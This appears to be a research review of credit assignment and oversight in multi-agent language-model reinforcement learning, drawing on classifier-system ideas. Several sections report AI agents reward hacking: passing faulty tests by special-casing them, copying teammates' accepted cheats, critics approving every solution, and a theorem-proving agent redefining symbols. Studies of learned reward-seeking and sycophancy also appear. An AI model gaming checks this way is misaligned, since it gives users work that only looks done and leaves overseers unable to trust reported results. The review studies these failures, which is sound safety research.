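In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two agents solve mathematics problems through dialogue. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both use the same network with different instructions, and every turn receives the same reward, based on the final answer.

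The researchers measured a turn's influence by blocking the network's attention to it and seeing how much the predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The agent often left its turn blank or copied the plan it had been given. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. An instruction not to give trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

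Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each dialogue's update by its number of turns. If a dialogue of two turns and one of six both reach the right answer, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/6 in the long one, so the short dialogue is reinforced three times as strongly per turn. Early in training, dialogues with a lazy agent tended to be shorter. By the same arithmetic, the formula should also penalise short dialogues more when they fail, although the researchers say it penalises them less. The bias towards short dialogues therefore depends on successful ones.

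Their system, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds a reward based on how much a turn influences the next one. Because a single dialogue gives a poor estimate of influence, it averages over turns with similar content from different dialogues. Another reward teaches the reasoning agent when to discard its earlier work and start over. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

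| Base model | Single agent, trained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The researchers removed one part of Dr. MAMR at a time and tested the results on four benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the largest of the four, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 52.3 to 47.9 per cent when they restored the division and to 45.3 per cent when they removed the influence reward. Correcting the formula was therefore not enough by itself. The influence reward also carries a risk, because a misleading turn can change the next one as much as a helpful turn can. Only the reward for the final answer, which Dr. MAMR keeps, discourages misleading turns.

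### Team rewards against counterfactual rewards

Several experiments in 2026 directly compared a shared reward with one based on each agent's contribution. Li and colleagues trained a Thinker, which writes out its reasoning, and a Solver, which reads that reasoning and answers. The Thinker's reward was the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answered alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver received a mixture of the team's score and its score when it answered alone.

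With one training algorithm, the counterfactual reward beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five benchmarks. With another algorithm, it did better in four comparisons, worse in three and the same in three. The largest gains and losses were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. One model's score there fell from 57.5 to 45.0 per cent, a difference of five problems. Each figure comes from a single run, and the counterfactual method also used extra evaluations.

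Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker after training. On MATH500, the accuracy of the team built on Llama 3.1 fell only from 53.4 to 52.0 per cent, still above the untrained team's 46.2 per cent. Most of the improvement was therefore in the Solver's ability to answer without help. In the team built on the smallest Qwen model, accuracy fell from 61.0 to 56.4 per cent, so the Thinker accounted for more of the gain.

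Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the particular message it wrote. Suppose a team succeeds 80 per cent of the time after one message, 60 per cent after another, and 50 per cent with no message. Compared with removal, the messages get credits of 30 and 10, so even the worse one gets positive credit. Compared with their average of 70 per cent, they get 10 and −10. Both methods rank the messages the same way, but comparing with removal gives each message 20 points more, which matters if a designer compares credit between agents.

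Their method, C3, goes back to the point where an agent wrote its message, substitutes an alternative and reruns the rest of the team. The replay is exact, apart from random variation, if the log contains everything the later agents read. Hidden memory or a change in the outside world breaks that condition. With four reruns per message, C3's ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 separate reruns. The correlation for a critic trained on the same data was 0.29.

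Chen and colleagues used C3 to train a two-agent team and repeated the training five times. The team scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 74.5 per cent when trained with a shared reward and 69.3 per cent with a critic. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, teams trained with C3 and with the shared reward both scored 93.4 per cent.

The strongest counterexample is *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026). Three agents describe the left, right and central regions of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines their notes into a report. The shared reward is the quality of the final report. In the counterfactual version, each regional agent's reward is the drop in quality when the fourth agent writes the report without that agent's notes.

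The table below lists the comparisons. CheXbert F1 measures whether a report names the right medical conditions. The figures for Deshmukh and colleagues, whose experiments are described next, are average rewards over all of training.

| Study | Agents | Task | Shared reward | Counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | MATH500 | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | MATH500 | 74.5% | 82.8% |
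| Baba and colleagues | 4 | X-ray reports, CheXbert F1 | 0.556 | 0.518 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | 4 | Agreeing on correct science answers | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | 4 | Writing programs | 0.867 | 0.948 |

Baba and colleagues suggest that removing notes put the fourth agent in a situation it never faces in use. If so, the drop in quality reflected both the value of the notes and how well that agent coped without them. The shared reward did not produce lazy agents here either. Before the fourth agent combined the notes, the left-region agent scored 0.214 on left-sided findings and 0.011 on right-sided ones, and the right-region agent showed the reverse pattern. Each agent had a separate region to describe, so no teammate was already doing its job.

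Deshmukh and colleagues estimate credit without rerunning the task. Their method, COSAC, fits a simple model of the team's reward to existing trials, then uses the policies to simulate what later agents would have done after a different action. They tested it on artificial teams in which each agent saw the earlier agents' choices and picked one of four actions. The table gives average regret, so lower is better.

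| Agents | Shared reward | COSAC | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.273 |

The shared reward worked best with two agents, but COSAC overtook it as the teams grew, as expected from Wolpert and Tumer's argument about noise. C3 came last because every method had the same number of reward evaluations, and C3 used many of them on reruns, which left fewer for updates. In Chen and colleagues' own comparison, each method got eight complete answers per problem, and C3 reduced computation by reusing the first agent's messages.

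In the programming tests, four agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finished a program. COSAC's advantage there is less reliable than it looks, because one task out of ten accounted for 81 per cent of it. Both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

### Rewards that depend on other agents

A designer can also reward agents individually and build cooperation into the reward. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to debate a problem over several turns. A separate network scored each answer by estimating how likely it was to be correct. An agent's reward combined the score of its current answer with the average score of all the agents' later answers, so the agent gained from helping the others.

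When three agents trained on a language task debated mathematics problems, their accuracy rose from 67.7 per cent on the first turn to 72.0 per cent on the third, while that of untrained agents fell from 67.7 to 64.0 per cent. Separately, models trained on mathematics did no better than untrained ones when answering without a debate, so they had learned to use the discussion rather than more mathematics. Park and colleagues did not compare this reward with a plain team reward.

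In *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the agents supply the reward themselves. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes, and a third scores the solution from 1 to 3 in light of the criticism. The solver and the critic share a total reward of 1. A score of 3 gives all of it to the solver, a score of 1 gives all of it to the critic, and a score of 2 splits it evenly. The scoring agent gets nothing for a valid score and a penalty for an invalid one.

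When Xue and colleagues removed the scoring step, critics judged solutions directly and earned rewards for agreeing with one another. The agents learned to approve every solution, and rewards climbed towards the maximum while performance fell below that of untrained agents. The total reward could grow without the work improving, much as Baum and Durdanovic had seen programs exploit payment rules that created money. In the full system, the total reward was fixed and average rewards stayed near a half. Scores could still be wrong, but a solver and a critic could no longer both gain from a bad solution.

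The full system improved a single model's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points across seven benchmarks. In one multi-agent arrangement, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.6 to 72.4 per cent, but a single untrained model scored 84.0 per cent.

Agents can also trade their rewards. *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have partly conflicting goals and separate rewards from the start. In one kind of market, agents exchange shares that pay a fixed fraction of another agent's reward. In the other, an agent offers to pay a specific partner for a specific action. The environment enforces every deal.

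In the Refinery game, a refining agent can consume a raw resource for a reward of 0.02 or refine it so that another agent can consume it for 5. Without trade, it has no reason to refine. If it held a share worth a tenth of the consumer's reward, refining would earn it 0.5, which is 25 times what it gets from consuming the raw resource. In this game and a factory game with 8 and 16 agents, the highest total reward always came from a version with a market.

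Payments for actions were harder to learn. With 16 agents and five ordinary actions, for example, each agent would have 380 combinations of action and offer to choose from. One of the two learning algorithms did worse with this market. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, payments increased cooperation only when the price was negative. With a negative price, the agent that took the action named in an offer had to pay, so an offer naming betrayal worked as a fine.

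Schmid and colleagues say that they are not trying to solve the credit assignment problem, and shares can reintroduce it, because a shareholder receives its dividend whether or not it helped earn the reward. If every agent held an equal share of every agent's reward, each would receive the team average, which is as noisy as a team reward.

### Which lessons carry over from rules

Policies and classifier rules both have to learn from rewards that arrive after several of them have acted. In a classifier system, if A and P always acted together, no method based only on later rewards could distinguish their contributions. Policies vary their actions during training, which provides some of the missing evidence. If A sometimes idles, the team's reward drops on those trials, whatever P is doing. This evidence becomes rarer as A improves. Once A works on 99.9 per cent of trials, a batch of 16 has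 less than a 2 per cent chance of including one where A idles.

When every agent receives the final reward at once, credit doesn't have to pass slowly along the chain, but early agents can still be hard to judge. Chen and colleagues split their reruns in half and checked whether the first agent's messages ranked in the same order in both halves. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It was so low in the long chain mainly because the first agent only read the problem and had little effect on the result. More reruns would help only if the agent's messages differed in their effect on the result.

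The effects of free riding change most between classifier systems and teams of learned policies. In a fixed team of policies, P's reward can't cause A to be removed, as an idle rule's income could do to a useful rule in a classifier system, and the program compares A's actions only with A's other actions. Policies become idle because of noise, a teammate that can already do the job, or a flaw in the training formula like the one in ReMA. But idle agents can again displace useful ones whenever a program copies, removes or rewrites whole agents according to their income, as Economy of Minds does.

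ReMA falls between the two cases. Its agents share one network, so they don't compete for places, but an update for one role also changes the other. A behavior that earns reward in one role may therefore spread to the other without being copied.

Learned policies also respond to each other, so any measure of contribution is temporary. Park and colleagues show this in a model with two agents and two turns. Working independently gives a larger immediate reward, but collaborating can lead to a larger reward later. If the immediate rewards are 0.6 for independence and 0.4 for collaboration, and the later reward is 1, an agent should collaborate only if its partner collaborates at least half the time. In longer simulations, agents trained with a partner that collaborated at a fixed rate of 50 to 70 per cent tended to avoid collaboration, while two agents that adapted to each other collaborated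 much more.

Learned policies can find a better response to their neighbours within a single training run, whereas classifier rules depend on the genetic algorithm to produce one. Policies can also find a way to exploit the reward scheme just as quickly, as the critics in CoMAS did when they learned to approve everything.

Running the same situation again without one member directly tests that member's contribution, whether the members are rules or policies. With policies, the result depends on how the rest of the team has learned to behave. The agent that combined the X-ray notes had always received three sets during training. If it had also practised with one set missing, it might have written better reports without that set, and the regional agent that supplied it would then have appeared to contribute less.

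## Oversight and loss of variety in populations of AI agents

During training, a program can rerun a task with one agent changed or missing. Someone overseeing a deployed team of agents usually has much less information, often only a log of what each agent wrote and whether the task succeeded. The overseer has to use that information to decide which agent to correct, replace or trust with more work.

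### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can tell from the log which agent caused a failure and at which step. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The best of their three automated methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not reliable enough for practical use.

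Current models would probably score higher, but even a better model can't recover information that the log leaves out. Suppose a planner gives a vague instruction, a researcher looks up last year's figure instead of this year's, and a checker approves the figure. Any of the three could have prevented the failure, and the log doesn't show what the others would have done if one had acted differently.

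At the 2025 accuracy, an overseer who replaced the agent a language model blamed for each of 100 failures would replace the wrong one about 46 times. Economy of Minds rewrites whichever agent goes bankrupt, without having to identify the one at fault. That is an improvement only if the agents that go bankrupt are at fault more often than the agents a language model blames after reading the log.

Experiments can provide information missing from the log. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied which skills reinforcement learning had improved in agents that search for documents and answer questions. He divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. Within the same run, the trained agent handled some roles and its untrained version handled the rest. Four roles allow 16 combinations, which is enough to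 calculate each role's Shapley value.

Training raised scores by up to 32 points, and query writing never accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gain. In some smaller models, much of the gain depended on reasoning and the decision to search improving together, which a simple removal test would misjudge. For example, if the untrained agent scores 20, training either role alone brings it to 22, and training both brings it to 40, then switching either role back to its old version lowers the score by 18 points. The two losses add up to 36 points, although training gained only 20. Each role's Shapley value is 10, and an interaction term, 40 − 22 − 22 + 20 = 16, measures the part of the gain that required training both.

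Replacing an agent with an older version also keeps every role filled, whereas in the X-ray experiment an agent had to write reports with one set of notes missing. But with 20 roles, testing every combination of older and current versions would take more than a million trials.

Any method that blames a failure on one agent assumes that one agent was at fault. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published a catalogue of failures in language-model teams that gives reasons to doubt this assumption. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the catalogue covers 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The examples below come from *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026).

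| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from its task or role, or the team has no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | A conversation restarts, the team drifts off its task, or an agent ignores another's input |
| Verification | The team doesn't check a result, or checks it incorrectly |

If a team has no stopping rule, the fault lies with its designer, and replacing an agent won't help. An earlier version of the catalogue covered 150 tasks in five frameworks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Cemri's group found that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix the failures. The group didn't expect better underlying models to be enough either, since "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026)). The catalogue records how earlier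 models failed, so it can't show how far that prediction holds for the models of late 2026.

Assigning fault is even harder when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares Cemri's catalogue with failures among agents that hold private information and each serve a different principal, the person or organisation they act for. Some of Cemri's failures, such as a lost conversation history, don't occur in this setting because the agents share no process. New kinds of failure also appear, and an act that is loyal to one principal can be a failure for another. For example, an agent that refuses to reveal its client's highest price may be doing its job even if the refusal causes the deal to fall through.

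### When agents make the same mistakes

Agents that make different errors can correct one another. If five agents each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

Most teams probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all the agents get the same one question in ten wrong and their remaining errors are independent. Each agent is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the vote of five drops to 89 per cent, and adding agents can't raise it above 90. The overseer can't detect this drop from the agents' individual scores, which are the same in all three cases.

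Discussion can create shared errors even when agents start with different views. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases from teams that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In the first, agents criticised each other's forecasts until the team abandoned a minority view that was correct. In the second, agents seeking consensus settled around a midpoint. In the third, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how often teams lose correct answers in these ways.

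Training can remove variety before the agents interact. A language model trained repeatedly on its own output soon stops improving. To address this problem, Vighnesh Subramaniam and colleagues, in *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), made several copies of one model and trained each on different data from the copies' discussions, so that the copies specialised. The group kept a wider range of reasoning and improved for more rounds than a single model did. The separate training data worked much like separate niches in a rule population, because no copy had to learn from whatever the most successful copy produced.

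Reinforcement learning can also make a single model lose a rarely needed action. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies games in which a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When the models tried the hammer often enough during training, they learned to switch to it when it was better, and closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the untrained model and the best possible policy. When they rarely tried it, training cut the already small probability of using it by a quarter to a half.

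This happens because an action with a 1 per cent probability fails to appear in 92 per cent of batches of eight attempts. The program can't reward the hammer in batches where it doesn't appear, but it still rewards the key whenever the key works. A classifier system would lose its last copy of the rule for the hammer. Here the hammer only becomes less likely to be used, so it could in principle recover, but each decline makes evidence for it scarcer.

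The agents in the Economy of Minds market built by Qi and colleagues all run on one model. A filings specialist and a web-search specialist may therefore share a blind spot that no prompt has addressed, even if they have learned different procedures, so counting the kinds of agent would overstate the variety of such a population.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also become alike by copying what they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone, all running on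 gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7 per cent of the time.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33 per cent cheated. He traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

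Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

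Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record showed an accepted cheat followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That is slightly too strong given a fall of that size, but 34 per cent is still about five times the rate for agents working alone.

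In a classifier system, a low score makes a rule less likely to be copied. Vaid's rejected programs also had low scores, but they stayed in the record, where any teammate could read them. They contained a working way past the faulty test, which no honest program did. Vaid suggests that the record spreads cheating both by supplying this method and, when it carries an accepted label, by implying that cheating is allowed. Deleting rejected code might therefore work better than labelling it, though he leaves that to future research.

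Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it contained an accepted one. A warning placed as a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that submitted honest code. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached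 only 12 per cent.

Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours in later rounds, so copying may not explain the whole gap between 44 and 2 per cent. Agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail, with 14 per cent cheating after they had seen six failures and no cheating. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions in the networks followed the rule. A cheat can spread widely in these networks, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

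Mixing models could slow the spread of cheating. Suppose a cheating agent has six neighbours, and each has a 30 per cent chance of copying the cheat. Each cheat then leads to 1.8 more on average, and the cheating spreads. If half the agents run on a model that never copies, each cheat leads to only 0.9 more on average, and the cheating tends to die out. This calculation ignores shared neighbours and repeated exposure, and the designer would have to know which model resists copying. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

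Similar behaviour has appeared outside controlled comparisons. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of theorem-proving agents with a shared library. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so other agents found fraudulent techniques when they searched it for good ones.

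The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which some OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation considers it unclear how strong this spread was, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Why broadly useful habits spread in training

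Vaid's agents had fixed weights, and most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Training can make a habit more permanent, even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations. If each response has a fixed trait score s, and a training step multiplies that response's probability by ω, then

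change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user's suggestion. If a training step multiplies the probability of each of these by 1.1 and of every other response by 0.9, the covariance between agreement and reinforcement is 0.05, and agreement rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The equation measures exactly how much a trait gained from a step, but it doesn't explain why the trait was correlated with reinforcement.

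Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user, and rewarded it only for correct answers, whether or not it followed the hint. They varied how often the hints were right. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. A guess among the four options is right only a quarter of the time, so following these hints during training earned reward more often than guessing.

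Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking reasoning win even if it is initially very rare.

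A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, each of which multiplies the weight of any strategy it reinforces by 1.01. Every update reinforces a general strategy, while a local habit is reinforced only in its own environment. The general strategy starts with a thousandth of each habit's weight.

| Environments | Updates per local habit | Final weight of the general strategy, relative to a local habit |
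|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.7 |

The calculation assumes that every update to the general strategy carries over fully to all the environments, which real training may not achieve.

This resembles set pressure, the breeding advantage of broad rules in XCS. The comparison is an inference, not a finding from either field, but the Price equation fits both. In the earlier example with equal numbers of 0:1, 1:1 and #:1, the broad rule makes up a third of the population and receives half the births, so its ω is 1.5, the covariance is 1/6, and its share rises from a third to a half.

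However, XCS gives this advantage only to broad rules that are also accurate. A reward-seeking strategy could pass a similar test of accuracy, since it may earn reward reliably in every training environment and go wrong only when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. If training never includes such a case, there is no error to select against. An engineer can also see how broad a rule is by counting its wildcards, but has to run an experiment to find out whether a model seeks reward.

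Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) carried out such an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find it. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reward seeking but does not always do so, and neither experiment isolates the effect of varied training.

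An agent market might encourage the habit by showing agents their balances. Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can train a policy to pursue a displayed payoff in new domains at the expense of its real task. The model's weights in Economy of Minds never change, so they can't acquire this behavior, but Qi and colleagues suggest training the weights as future work.

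### Do not read earnings as proof of contribution

Of the four proposals drawn from classifier systems for overseeing such populations, this one has the most support. On Vaid's problems, correct programs always fail and only cheats can pass, so a market that paid for accepted code would pay only cheats. Even if only one task in ten had a faulty test, a cheat would earn 100 for every 90 an honest agent earned. If agents were copied in proportion to their income, cheats that started as 1 per cent of the population would make up about two thirds of it after 50 generations.

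Some of the most useful agents may receive no reward. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single warning in the chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84, but the agent that posted it would have failed the visible tests.

The program already collects earnings, though, and any substitute for them as evidence would take extra work. Earnings also carry some information, since scores on the finance task fell sharply when Qi and colleagues stopped copying their richest agents. An overseer who ignored earnings and relied on a language model to read the logs could easily do worse. It seems more sensible to use earnings to decide which agents to examine, including the poorest before the program deletes them.

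### Test contribution by removing an agent

A removal test can expose an idle agent that earns a good income, but it takes many runs. Suppose a team succeeds 80 per cent of the time with an agent and 75 per cent without it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an overseer needs about 1,100 runs with the agent and 1,100 without. Testing every member of a team of 20 takes about 23,000 runs, since all the tests can share the same full-team runs. For agents that send emails or spend money, many of those runs would have to be simulated.

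Removing an agent shows how much it adds to the measured score, but if the score is flawed, more runs would not fix it. If an overseer removed the only cheat from one of Vaid's teams, the number of accepted programs would fall, and the cheat would appear valuable. The cheat might also still affect the team after its removal, since teammates could copy its code from the record. The overseer therefore needs a separate check, such as hidden tests, that the result is worth having.

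Duplicate agents are easier to handle, because a program can remove one agent at a time and test again before it deletes another. Agents that matter only as a group need a design like Selvendran's, which takes many more runs.

### Separate selection from control

XCS chooses which rules to breed by their accuracy and which actions to take by their predicted payoff. Economy of Minds partly separates these decisions, because frozen bids determine which agent acts and wealth determines which agents the program copies or removes. A rich agent can't get more turns by raising its bid. But agents still earn their wealth by acting, so an agent that bids more than its work is worth can block better agents until its money runs out.

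Vaid's experiments suggest another use for the idea, because agents treated the accepted label as guidance on what to do next as well as a record of a test result. A designer could keep the results that decide promotion out of the shared record or, as Vaid recommends, mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Che and Wu's result is another reason to hide the score used to select agents from the agents themselves.

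Agents would then lose feedback that could help them improve, and the designer would have to maintain two measures. XCS had a similar drawback because it needed extra rules.

Separating the two signals may also help less than expected. When Vaid removed both the labels and the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still copied the cheat. By the Price equation, a trait that correlates with either signal can still spread through it. Two signals are also no safer than one if both depend on the same faulty test, so the second has to come from evidence that the first doesn't use.

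### Protect rare specialists

Rent and selection by income both put an agent at risk if the team seldom needs it. Suppose a specialist starts with 20, pays rent of 0.5 per task, and handles a situation that comes up once in 100 tasks. Its money lasts for 40 tasks, and there is only a 33 per cent chance that the situation comes up in that time. The program will usually remove the specialist before it can act.

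The designer could waive the rent or reserve a place for each type of agent. In an Economy of Minds population of 10 to 17 agents, one reserved place would take up 6 to 10 per cent of the total. It would also use computing power, because the language model has to decide at every step whether to activate each agent. For a single model that is losing a rare skill, the designer could include the situation that calls for it more often in training, but the model might then use that skill when a more common one would do.

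A reserved place protects an agent whether it is useful or idle. In the prediction-market case, the team should have kept its minority view, but most minority views are presumably in the minority because they are wrong. The designer therefore has to know which rare agents are worth keeping. Neither an agent's income nor an ordinary removal test will show this if the situation the agent handles doesn't arise during the test. Deliberately creating that situation is a better test, but the designer has to think of it in advance.

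Language-model agents can be easier to restore than rules. When all the agents share one model, a program can delete a specialist but keep its prompts, which take up very little storage, whereas a classifier system that loses its last copy of a rule has to discover it again. The stored prompts are useful only if an agent or a person notices that the rare situation the specialist handles has arisen and brings it back.
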